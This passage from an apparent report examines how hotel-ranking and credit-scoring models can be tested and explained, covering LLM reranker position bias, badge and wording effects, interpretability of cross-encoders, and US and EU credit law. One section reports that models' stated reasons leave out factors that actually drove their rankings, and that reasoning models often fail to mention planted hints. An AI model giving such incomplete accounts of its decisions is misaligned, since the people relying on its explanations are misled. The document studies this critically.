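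An average result isn't enough, because it can hide losses in particular cases. Milli and colleagues' experiment found a small overall gain but a larger loss on political tweets, and a hotel ranking could likewise improve value for weekend visitors while worsening it for families. The trial should also move some hotels at random, because if hotel B always stays in fourth place, nobody will find out how many travellers it would have suited.

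Models with equal scores in training may also differ in usefulness. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines separate tolerances for a model's prediction error and for the usefulness of the decisions made with it. For a hotel site, usefulness depends mostly on which hotels reach the first page. According to *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), a fair comparison under limited resources gives every model the same number of places to fill. So the site should compare its candidate models' first pages and report how many hotels appear on some but not others.

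Even a careful trial will fail to distinguish between some models. The site would need about 4,400 ratings for each ranking to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the overall gain at Twitter. For a difference of 0.01, it would need nearly 160,000. A large booking site could collect that many, but a small one would have to choose between its best models on other grounds, such as how much each relies on commission.

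## Whether a language model's ranking can be traced to reasons

A language-model ranker might seem to need much less of this testing. The site gives the model a traveller's request, 25 hotels and the instruction "Put the best value first. Price and reviews matter most." Because the prompt states the declared purpose directly, nobody has to ask whether clicks or bookings were a good stand-in for it. The argument from purpose then needs only one premise about the model, that it ranks as the prompt tells it to.

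The site can also leave commission out of the prompt. If commission doesn't reach the model in some other way, the model can't rank by it. That is a firmer assurance than any test of a network trained on revenue can give.

### Scores, pairs and lists

Operators can prompt the model in three ways. These have the same names as training methods, but here the names describe what each prompt contains.

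| Method | What the model receives | Requests needed for 25 hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One hotel, to score | 25 |
| Pairwise | Two hotels, to choose between | 300, or 600 with each pair shown both ways round |
| Listwise | All the hotels, to put in order | 1 |

*How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) compared 22 methods of these kinds. Language models ranked well on familiar searches but less consistently on new ones, and some fairly small pointwise models gave good results with little computation. Pointwise ranking is also the easiest to defend, because a hotel's score depends only on the request and that hotel. Pairwise answers can contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Listwise ranking takes little computation and lets the model compare the hotels with each other, but their order in the prompt can affect the result.

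### What an instruction controls

Language models are good at following instructions about specific product attributes. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and told models to buy a product within a budget, in a given colour or from a given brand. The newest models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, almost never failed.

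Instructions about a user's preferences also strongly affect a model's choices. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models two products to choose from and sometimes added a sentence about the user. An expert's recommendation had almost no effect when the models were told that the user didn't trust experts. When they were told that the user highly valued experts, they chose the recommended product nearly every time, and price and ratings hardly mattered.

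Stating a purpose does change the ranking, but the effect is closer to all-or-nothing than gradual. Cherep and colleagues also found that once a product was clearly cheaper, a further price cut made little difference. A traveller on a tight budget still wants a decent room, so "good value" depends on how much extra a better room is worth to them. An instruction that price and reviews matter most doesn't specify that amount.

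The site would have to measure the trade-off the model actually makes. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) did this for twelve models in more than 60,000 requests. Each model chose one of five invented hotels, with every feature varied at random, for a budget family, an eco-conscious couple or a business traveller. These are the average effects, as of June 2026.

| Feature | Change in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
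|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 |
| High price | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| Many reviews | +8.3 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |
| Managers reply to reviews | +0.1 (no detectable effect) |

A site could use such a table to name its main parameters. It would then have to explain why an environmental certificate should count for more than a large number of reviews, when nobody asking for good value had requested a certificate. The eco-conscious couple will have raised the certificate's average. *PriceBench* (2026) offers a similar test with profiles of 179 real New York hotels, and runs every choice twice with the order of the options swapped.

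The measurements can go out of date even if the site doesn't change its prompt. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row when Google replaced a preview of the model with the official release. A site that rents its model from a supplier would need to repeat its tests after each update, and perhaps give hoteliers 15 days' notice of the result.

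### The order of the candidates

A prompt has to list hotels in some order, even if they have no natural one. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small language models lists of 25 films or books and shuffled each list 20 times. They read the rankings from the models' internal probabilities, so only the shuffling could change the result. The average agreement between two rankings of the same items was between 0.58 and 0.70 on Kendall's tau, which means that 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs in a list were ranked in opposite orders on average.

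*ResRank* (2026) attributes this sensitivity to the fact that most language models process each item in light of the items before it but not those after it. Reversing the list lowered the ResRank model's score by more than six points on average across a standard set of search tests. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) suggests that the uneven placement of relevant documents in the training examples is a second cause. It proposes a correction based on inverse propensity weighting, the method search engines use to correct click data.

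*ResRank* argues that the problem is smaller in practice than it looks, because an earlier stage of the search has usually put the candidates in rough order of relevance. That wouldn't reassure a hotelier, because the site's first stage may sort by expected revenue instead. If it does, and the model favours hotels near the top of the list, commission affects the final order, even though the site could truthfully tell the owner of hotel A that its language model never sees commission.

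Larger models have the same weakness. Allouah and colleagues showed models eight products in two rows of four and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer the right. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. Shops often put good products in the top row, so preferring that row could be sensible, but telling the models to ignore position made little difference, even when they received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page.

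Other studies find much smaller effects. Baig and colleagues estimate that first place is worth about $12 a night on average, although one model's preference for it was about ten times the average. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that most of its models chose almost evenly from all positions and people favoured some positions more than the models did.

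The closeness of the options probably explains some of the difference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position matters mainly when two options are about equally attractive. Cherep and colleagues' results fit this: Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 2 percentage points less likely to choose the product it had seen first in ordinary pairs, but 47 points less likely in pairs matched on price and rating. Position seems to work largely as a tie-breaker, so it would matter most for hotels as close as A and B.

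Something has to break ties, and a site could do it fairly by shuffling the hotels before each request. Shuffling repeatedly could also make the ranking more stable. When Bito and colleagues combined the rankings from three shuffles, agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.80. Choosing one item at a time and reshuffling the rest raised it to between 0.76 and 0.83, but took 25 requests instead of one. Training can make rankings even more stable. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved an irrelevant item through every place in the input list. The item's average final rank varied by 3.09 places with an ordinary model, but by only 0.06 with a model designed to ignore position.

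A site that tested only accuracy could easily miss the problem. One correction that Bito and colleagues tried was the best at getting a relevant item into the top five, but its rankings of the same list were almost uncorrelated from one shuffle to the next (tau below 0.13).

The order in which offers arrive can also affect the choices of models that act as shopping agents. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where software agents negotiated with simulated businesses, every model tended to accept the first offer it received. The rate ranged from 60% for GPT-4.1 in one setting to 100% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in others. If travellers' agents behave like this, a hotel could win bookings by replying quickly, though no booking site would have listed reply speed as a ranking factor.

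### Badges and wording

Commission could also influence the model's ranking through badges. Allouah and colleagues estimated that an "Overall Pick" label would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would lower the same 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Favouring a product with a badge is reasonable if the shop awards badges on merit. But if the hotel site gave badges to hotels that paid more commission, a model with no access to commission data would still favour those hotels.

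Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured such effects in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026). They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the price increase that each sentence offset for headphones.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
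| Best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

The bottom row is the hardest to justify. The two sentences state the same fact, so no purpose a shop would declare could explain why one is worth a fifth of the price. Llama-3.3-70B was indifferent between them, which gives an operator a good reason to prefer it on this point. The gaps between models are harder to interpret, because the price increase a sentence can offset also depends on how strongly the model reacts to price. Claude Sonnet usually chose the product recommended by experts when prices were equal, but it reacts so sharply to price that a 1.6% increase cancelled the effect.

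Auditors who only count choices would miss much of the variation in how strongly added sentences influence a model. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time under six conditions, but the price increases those sentences could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

The wording of the task also matters, but less. Baig and colleagues found the same general pattern across nine versions of their prompt. When Buecheler and colleagues reworded their prompt in four equivalent ways, the stronger effects shifted by up to about 8 percentage points. So a site that edits its prompt, even if only for style, should repeat its audit.

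Travellers' prompts can also affect the ranking. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short user request, of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the tendency to recommend sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the products were harmful. This helps travellers who know what to ask for, but it also means the operator's prompt does not fully explain how the ranking works.

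### The model's own account

Unlike Airbnb's network, a language model can write a paragraph explaining why it ranked hotel B above hotel A. If that paragraph could serve as the statement of reasons, it would largely solve the operator's problem.

Baig and colleagues asked each model for its reasons and compared how often it named each feature with how much that feature affected its choices. The Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 when they rank the features identically, was between 0.59 and 0.85. List position and the number of reviews affected the models' choices, but their explanations left out both and cited brand more often than its tiny effect warranted. A site that published these explanations as its main parameters would get much of the list right, but it would fail the Commission's test of a "true reflection" of what determines ranking because it would omit position,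 the influence a hotelier would most want to know about.

Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) notes that even advanced *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have often failed to mention such hints. How often a model mentions them can depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

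If rankings follow the same pattern, a model's explanation might mention a suspicious "Sponsored" label but omit a badge that the model had treated as useful. The rates may be quite different, though, because hotel rankings don't have right answers as logic puzzles do. *Lie to Me* also cites a more encouraging comparison that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models that answer directly, although that comparison tested only one kind of hint.

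In at least some rankers, the content of the written reasoning affects the ranking. The ranker in *Re³Rank* (2026) writes a passage of reasoning, about 881 tokens long on average, and then uses it to score the candidates. To test whether the content mattered, the researchers replaced the passage with the user's question, repeated to the same length. In results from November 2026, the original reasoning improved the ranking by a modest 1.13 points over this substitute. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which is mainly about models that predict human choices, warns that text can help with a prediction without explaining the decision. The same caution applies here, since the passage could help the ranker find good hotels without containing its reason for putting B above A.

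An operator could reply that the account doesn't have to be faithful. Górski's point about judges would apply to models too. The model's paragraph might be a good argument for putting B first, whatever caused the model to rank it there.

The comparison with a judge fails if the model's stated reasons don't limit how it can rank. A judge who gives a reason in one case is expected to follow it in the next, and a higher court can check. Suppose the site gives the model the same hotels in reverse order, and the model now puts A first, citing its low price, when it had just put B first, citing its reviews. Each explanation may be sensible, but neither gives A's owner a reason that the site is prepared to stand by. The site could fix this by adopting a rule, such as that better reviews outweigh a price difference of up to €10, and rejecting any ranking that breaks it. The rule would then justify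 the ranking, and the model would only draft an explanation of how the rule applies in each case.

Developers can make matters worse by rewarding explanations that people like, since a false explanation can be clear and persuasive. *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System* (2025) evaluated its explanations by asking five people to rate them on those two qualities, which are reasonable to want in a shopping assistant.

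### Looking inside a neural ranker

*Mechanistic interpretability* looks for the cause of an order inside the network. Researchers try to identify the components that do a particular job and work out how they do it. The best-developed results for ranking concern the hand-written search formula BM25. For each query word *t* found in the document, it adds

IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / ( f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length) )

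Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the document, and IDF, short for inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words. The constant *k* controls how quickly repeating a word stops raising the score, and *b* sets the discount for length. With *k* at 1.2 and a document of average length, a word that occurs once adds its IDF to the score, a word that occurs twice adds 1.38 times its IDF, and a word that occurs ten times adds 1.96 times its IDF.

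Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, studied a small *cross-encoder*, a language model that reads a query and a document together and gives the document a score. They looked at its *attention heads*, the components that pass information between words. Their main method, *path patching*, works like a counterfactual audit inside the network:

1. Take two documents that differ by one word, such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and the same sentence with "Quebec" added at the end.
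2. Run the model on both and record what every component produces.
3. Run the first document again, but replace one head's output with its output from the second, and hold the other components fixed.
4. If the score rises, that head carries information about the extra match. Repeat the process to find out which earlier heads supply it.

They found 13 attention heads that match words in the query with identical or similar words in the document. These heads' outputs also reflect repetition and document length. Four later heads appear to combine the matches with each word's rarity, which the model stores in the table that turns words into numbers.

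Experiments that altered the model support this account. When the researchers disabled the matching heads, the average score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. When they edited the table to make "computer" count as a rarer word, a document that just repeated "computer" generally scored higher. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect.

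### How much of the ranking this explains

Lu and colleagues then built a simple formula from the parts they had found and compared its scores with the model's on 12 datasets. The median correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25. A correlation of 0.84 means the formula accounts for about 70% of the variation in the model's scores.

They also report that the formula achieved 88.4% of the model's ranking quality, with an average NDCG of 0.451 against the model's 0.510. That percentage makes the formula look better than it is, because a version with random inputs still reached 0.350. The formula therefore closes a little under two thirds of the gap between random inputs and the real model. Some of the remaining gap may come from the parts of the network between the attention heads, which the team didn't analyse.

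Not all rankers work the same way. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) compared the same type of model, MiniLM, with two versions of another, MonoBERT. All three had heads that match words, but only MiniLM seemed to rely on signs that a document was irrelevant. Some components mattered only for subjects outside the training data. *MechIR* (2025) found that matching was much more spread out in *bi-encoders*, which process the query and the document separately.

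These models are all far smaller than the ones that answer travellers' questions. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) tested whether large language models rank news articles roughly as BM25 would. They didn't, and they differed too much from one another for a single interpretable policy to describe them all.

A regulator could still use a finding like that of Lu and colleagues. It could confirm an operator's claim that matching the traveller's words is a main parameter, and, unlike a Shapley share, it would supply a rule that people already know how to defend. Rare words should count for more because they are better evidence of what the traveller wants, and the discount for length is just as easy to defend. Although nobody chose these rules for the network, an operator who finds them there can adopt them for the same reasons BM25's designers did.

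The regulator couldn't conclude that the unexplained part is harmless, because it could include a preference for chains. Such a preference would matter most when several hotels match the request equally well, since word matching then doesn't separate them. To rule this out, the regulator would still have to change "independent" to "chain" in a hotel's description, keep the hotel's place in the prompt the same, and check whether its rank changes.

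## What credit regulation shows

American regulators have questioned statistical scores since the 1970s. Lenders refuse applicants whose credit scores fall below a cut-off. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now writes. Regulation B lets a lender justify one use of a score by its purpose, but requires a different kind of explanation when the lender refuses an applicant.

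### A licence to use age

Age helps to predict repayment, but it is also a protected characteristic. Under section 1002.2(p) of Regulation B, as the CFPB publishes it, a lender may use age as a predictive factor only in a scoring system that meets four conditions. The lender, or whoever built the system, must have:

- derived it from data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period;
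- developed it for the purpose of evaluating creditworthiness, with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts;
- developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods;
- revalidated it periodically, and adjusted it as necessary to keep it predictive.

This comes close to writing the argument from purpose into law. A lender's training objective is also easier to defend than clicks, because a lender that wants repayment can train on repayment. But the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

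The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* suggests that lenders revalidate a scoring system by checking what share of borrowers in each score band fall behind on payments. If 4% of a band fell behind when the lender validated the system and 9% do now, the score no longer indicates the same risk. A lender that buys its system must still validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them.

Regulation B allows a lender to justify using age by proving the system's fitness, but only within limits. A system that fails the conditions is still legal, but the lender may then consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness. A lender may not use race or sex, however accurate the system is. Applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as favourable a weight for age as the most favoured younger group, so a lender with excellent evidence that 75-year-olds default more often would still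 have to disregard it.

Bank supervisors have asked for similar evidence about models in general. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to examine the reasoning behind a model's design, monitor the model in use and compare its forecasts with what happened. They also wanted people independent enough of the developers to challenge the model. But the supervisors mainly wanted to protect banks from bad models, so a bank could satisfy them without giving any applicant a reason for its decision.

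### What a refused applicant must get

The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refused applicant is entitled to an *adverse action notice* that states the specific, principal reasons. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. So the lender can't reply that its system has a proper purpose and a good record, because that would be equally true for every applicant it refused.

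CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the reasons American courts and Congress have given for requiring lenders to send notices explaining credit refusals. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reason can correct a mistake or try to improve their credit.

The lender can give reasons that explain very little, though. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, it must name the factors it actually scored, but "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must also name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the connection with repayment is unclear.

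The credit-scoring table that Selbst and Barocas discuss shows how little such a notice can convey. An applicant who got 27 points for length of residence and read "length of residence" in the notice would probably conclude that they should stay at their current address. They could have had the full 39 points at once by moving. The notice would have been accurate but would have given them neither a justification nor useful advice.

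### Computing the reasons from a scorecard

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 170.

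| | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 66 | 6 | 85 | **25** |
| Card balances | 35 | 55 | **20** | 58 | 23 |
| Length of residence | 27 | 32 | 5 | 33 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 22 | 2 | 29 | 9 |
| Total | 142 | 175 | 33 | 205 | 63 |

The main reason is card balances under the first method and payment history under the second. The lender may lawfully use either method, or any other with "substantially similar" results, although the two approved methods don't always give the same result.

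Each shortfall is the factor's Shapley share with its sign reversed, so it depends on the baseline, as hotel B's shares did. Regulation B handles this by convention, accepting either of two sensible baselines without determining which is correct. A lender can therefore produce a notice, and an examiner can check the arithmetic. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but states that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

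### Computing them from a complex model

A network or a set of boosted trees has no points for each factor, so the lender needs an attribution method. A typical procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a reference group, such as applicants who only just passed.
2. Compute each variable's share of the gap between the applicant's score and the group's average.
3. Combine variables that measure much the same thing, such as several records of late payments.
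4. Take the few groups that lowered the score most.
5. Translate each into a *reason code*, a standard phrase such as "balances too high compared with credit limits".

Each step gives the lender some discretion. If it doesn't combine the late-payment variables, each one's effect may be too small to reach the top four. If it combines too many variables, the phrase becomes vague.

In 2022, FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and academic researchers tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on lending models. Some tools identified the variables behind refusals reasonably well, even in complex models. No tool was best at everything, and the results depended on how people used them. These findings are encouraging for lenders prepared to test their tools, but lenders can't assume that a tool will produce accurate notices because it is well known.

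A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, comes closer to requiring lenders to disclose the relative importance of factors. If a lender relied on a credit score to refuse an applicant, it must tell the applicant the key factors that lowered the score, in order of their effect. The lender must still give its reasons for the refusal, since it may refuse someone for something that a credit bureau's score doesn't include.

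### Two circulars, and the duty they described

In May 2022 the CFPB said that lenders may not skip the specific reasons even if their models are too complex to yield any. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is "not a cognizable defense", and a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that means it can't give accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that explanations added afterwards only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some opaque models. In principle this position could rule out a model that predicts repayment better than any other.

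The following year, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed reasons that are too vague. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of their profession, and the lender, believing that profession affects future earnings, gives the reason as "insufficient projected income". The CFPB thought this would probably break the law, because the applicant was entitled to know the factor the model had scored, and the lender had instead given what it believed to be the purpose of that factor.

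Likewise, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop probably can't just give "purchasing history" as the reason, and may have to name the type of shop. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced people's credit for using pawn shops and nightclubs, among other places. Customers who learned the reason could at least object to it.

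Neither circular is in effect. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) lists both among the guidance the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents (NCLC, 2025). The agency wanted to reduce both the burden on companies and its own enforcement work, and it said the withdrawal was not necessarily final. It didn't single out either circular as a misreading of the law.

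Congress wrote the duty to give specific reasons into the Act (15 U.S.C. 1691(d)), so it doesn't depend on the circulars. Regulation B and its commentary still require the reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". None of these texts makes an exception for opaque models. Lenders therefore have the same obligation as before, but less official guidance on how it applies to machine learning and less reason to expect the CFPB to pursue them. NCLC advises consumers' lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

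### Two European rulings

In the EU, the right to an explanation of an automated credit score comes from data protection law, and two rulings by the Court of Justice have strengthened it. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to the refusal of a loan. SCHUFA argued in effect that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could have disclaimed the decision, and the bank could have truthfully said it didn't know how the score worked.

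In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such an account must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step would be sufficient. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

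The Court thus endorsed something close to Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual explanations. An American notice might give "card balances" as the reason, while an Austrian one might say that the applicant would have passed if her balances had been €800 lower. The Austrian answer is more useful, and a company can compute it even from an opaque model, but the applicant still wouldn't know why €800 should matter that much.

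### The insurance regulators' question

State insurance regulators in the United States review the variables that insurers use to set prices. In 2020 their national association published guidance on reviewing predictive models, which recommends that officials obtain a *rational explanation* for each variable. This is a plausible account of how the variable relates to the risk of a loss, in terms an educated layperson can understand. The insurer doesn't have to prove causation.

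An insurer can easily justify charging more for higher annual mileage, since people who drive more have more chances to crash. It would have difficulty justifying a higher price for people whose email addresses contain numbers, even if the correlation with crashes were strong. In a credit notice, by contrast, a lender has to disclose a factor whose relevance is unclear but doesn't have to explain how it relates to credit risk.

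People are good at inventing plausible stories, so a false one may pass the test, as Selbst and Barocas warned about familiar explanations generally. The test is also better at justifying the direction of a factor's effect than its size. The story about crashes explains why high mileage should raise the price, but it fits a 10% increase as well as a 40% one, so the insurer has to defend the size with its claims data. That division seems sensible, and the hotel site could copy it by giving a reason why each main factor should help or hurt a hotel, and trial results to show how much. The test is harder to apply when hundreds of variables interact, because an official would have to read hundreds of stories, and a variable might raise the price for some drivers and lower it for others.

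### The effects test

For nearly fifty years, Regulation B also recognised a way to challenge a score even if it had a good purpose and accurate notices. Under the *effects test*, also called *disparate impact*, a practice could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate if it fell more heavily on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need "that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reproduces the old wording, which dates from 1977 and builds on Supreme Court employment cases.

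Consumer Federation of America (2019) describes who must prove what under the similar test in housing law:

1. The person complaining identifies a specific practice and proves that it causes the disparity.
2. The company proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with less discriminatory effect.

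A company relies on its purpose at the second step. The third step compares the means it chose with the alternatives, so a good purpose isn't enough if a fairer model would have served it.

Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and 4% of the approved borrowers default. The lender can show a business need to avoid bad loans. Then an expert retrains the model without one variable. The new version approves 70% of White applicants and 66% of Black applicants, and defaults stay at 4%. The purpose justifies using a model but not the ten-point gap, because the lender could have had the same default rate with a four-point gap. If defaults had risen to 4.3%, the parties would have had to argue over what "reasonably" and "as well" mean.

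NCLC's *Appendix B Examples of Discrimination* (2025) describes a real model that used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. The model was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White applicants. The college default rate may well have predicted repayment, but the effects test would have required the lender to consider whether something about the applicants themselves could have predicted repayment equally well.

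Learned models made the test easier to use in one respect: there are often many equally good models, so a less discriminatory one is more likely to exist, and a lender can search for it by computer. But they made the test harder for applicants, who rarely have the lender's data and may not know which of several hundred variables to name in the first step.

### From effects to intentions

Regulation B has not included the effects test since 21 July 2026. The CFPB proposed the change in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025) and adopted it largely unaltered in April 2026. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the test, and the commentary on scoring systems no longer warns that neutral factors in a validated score could still be challenged under it.

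Intentional discrimination remains illegal. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that this includes cases where a lender designs or applies neutral criteria as proxies, intending to help or harm a protected group.

An intent standard fits learned models badly. If a network learns that a combination of postcode and shopping habits predicts default, and the combination closely tracks race, nobody designed a proxy. Consumer Federation of America (2025) asked the CFPB how it would find discrimination in models with thousands of data points, and cited an online lender that claimed to have more than ten thousand potential variables. A marketplace that never chose its weights struggles to give reasons for them under Article 5, whereas a lender in the same position has a defence under the new Regulation B. The lender also has a motive not to look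 for such patterns, because what it found might hurt its case in court.

The legal dispute is about the words of the Act. The CFPB reads the ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics as covering only how lenders treat people. NCLC replies that the Supreme Court accepted the effects test under similarly worded employment law, and that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting to the test. Courts may reach their own view, since they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

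The National Fair Housing Alliance challenged the rule in federal court in Washington in May 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case in federal court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

The Fair Housing Act still allows effects-test claims over mortgages, although the federal housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on them. Applicants for credit cards and car loans depend on state law for such claims. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 promising to keep enforcing civil rights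 protections, including in lending.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026). It raises the serious objection that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. A lender does have to measure the racial gap in a model's results to search for a model with a smaller one. But it is less clear that choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models wrongs anyone, particularly if neither model uses the applicant's race as an input.

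### Simple models, or simple descriptions of complex ones

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines how a regulator might reduce such a gap when it can't understand the whole model. The regulator could require lenders to use simple models, or let them use complex ones and set limits on a simple description of how the model behaves.

The researchers tested both options on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used 518 variables to predict whether each person would repay over the next two years. Race was not among them, but the researchers estimated it from names and addresses to measure the gap. The simple model was a linear formula with five variables.

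For the complex model, the regulator first summarises the scores with a linear formula in five variables. It then replaces the weights in that summary with weights it prefers, and leaves the rest of the model alone:

new score = regulator's summary + (lender's score − summary of lender's score)

The part in brackets is what the five variables don't capture, so the lender keeps most of its model's detail. The regulator can choose the five variables in two ways. A *general* summary uses those that best predict repayment. A *targeted* summary uses those most closely related to the regulator's concern, in this case differences between minority and other applicants.

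The table shows results for people whose data the researchers kept out of training, assuming the lender approves anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.55 | 10.1 | **0.093** |
| Simple, five variables | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Complex, limits on a general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
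| Complex, limits on a targeted summary | **0.04** | **4.0** | 0.103 |

The complex model with limits was both more accurate than the simple one and more equal. Blattner and colleagues found a similar pattern for a regulator worried about how loans would perform in a recession. They also worked out when to expect it. With *f* as the lender's ideal model, *f\** as the regulator's, and *x′β* as a linear formula in a few variables, limits on a summary work better if

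min E[(f − f\* − x′β)²] < min E[(f\* − x′β)²]

The left side is how much of the disagreement between lender and regulator a simple formula would miss, and the right side is how much of the regulator's own ideal model would be lost if it were simplified. A regulator that objects to one or two parts of a complicated but mostly sensible model should therefore leave it complicated and address those parts.

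This is good evidence against requiring five-variable formulas, but weaker evidence against readable models in general. A model built from curves could use far more of the 518 variables, and Rudin would expect it to close much of the difference in accuracy. The approval gap also vanishes only at the 85% cut-off. Average scores still differ by four points, which would matter if the lender used them to set interest rates. The lender in this model wants only accurate predictions, but a lender that wanted to exclude minority applicants could hide the effect in the part that the summary doesn't capture.

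The targeted summary did best because the regulator decided what it was worried about before choosing what to measure. At the hotel site, a summary based on price and reviews might describe most of the ranking but miss the dispute about commission.

The limits also bring back weights that somebody chose. One variable in the general summary was the percentage of a person's credit accounts on which they had ever fallen behind. Its weight in predicting default was 0.256 in the lender's model, and the regulator's limit reduced it to 0.143. Past lateness predicts default better than the lower weight reflects, so the regulator can't defend 0.143 as the most accurate weight. It has to argue that a more equal result justifies losing some accuracy, and specify how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

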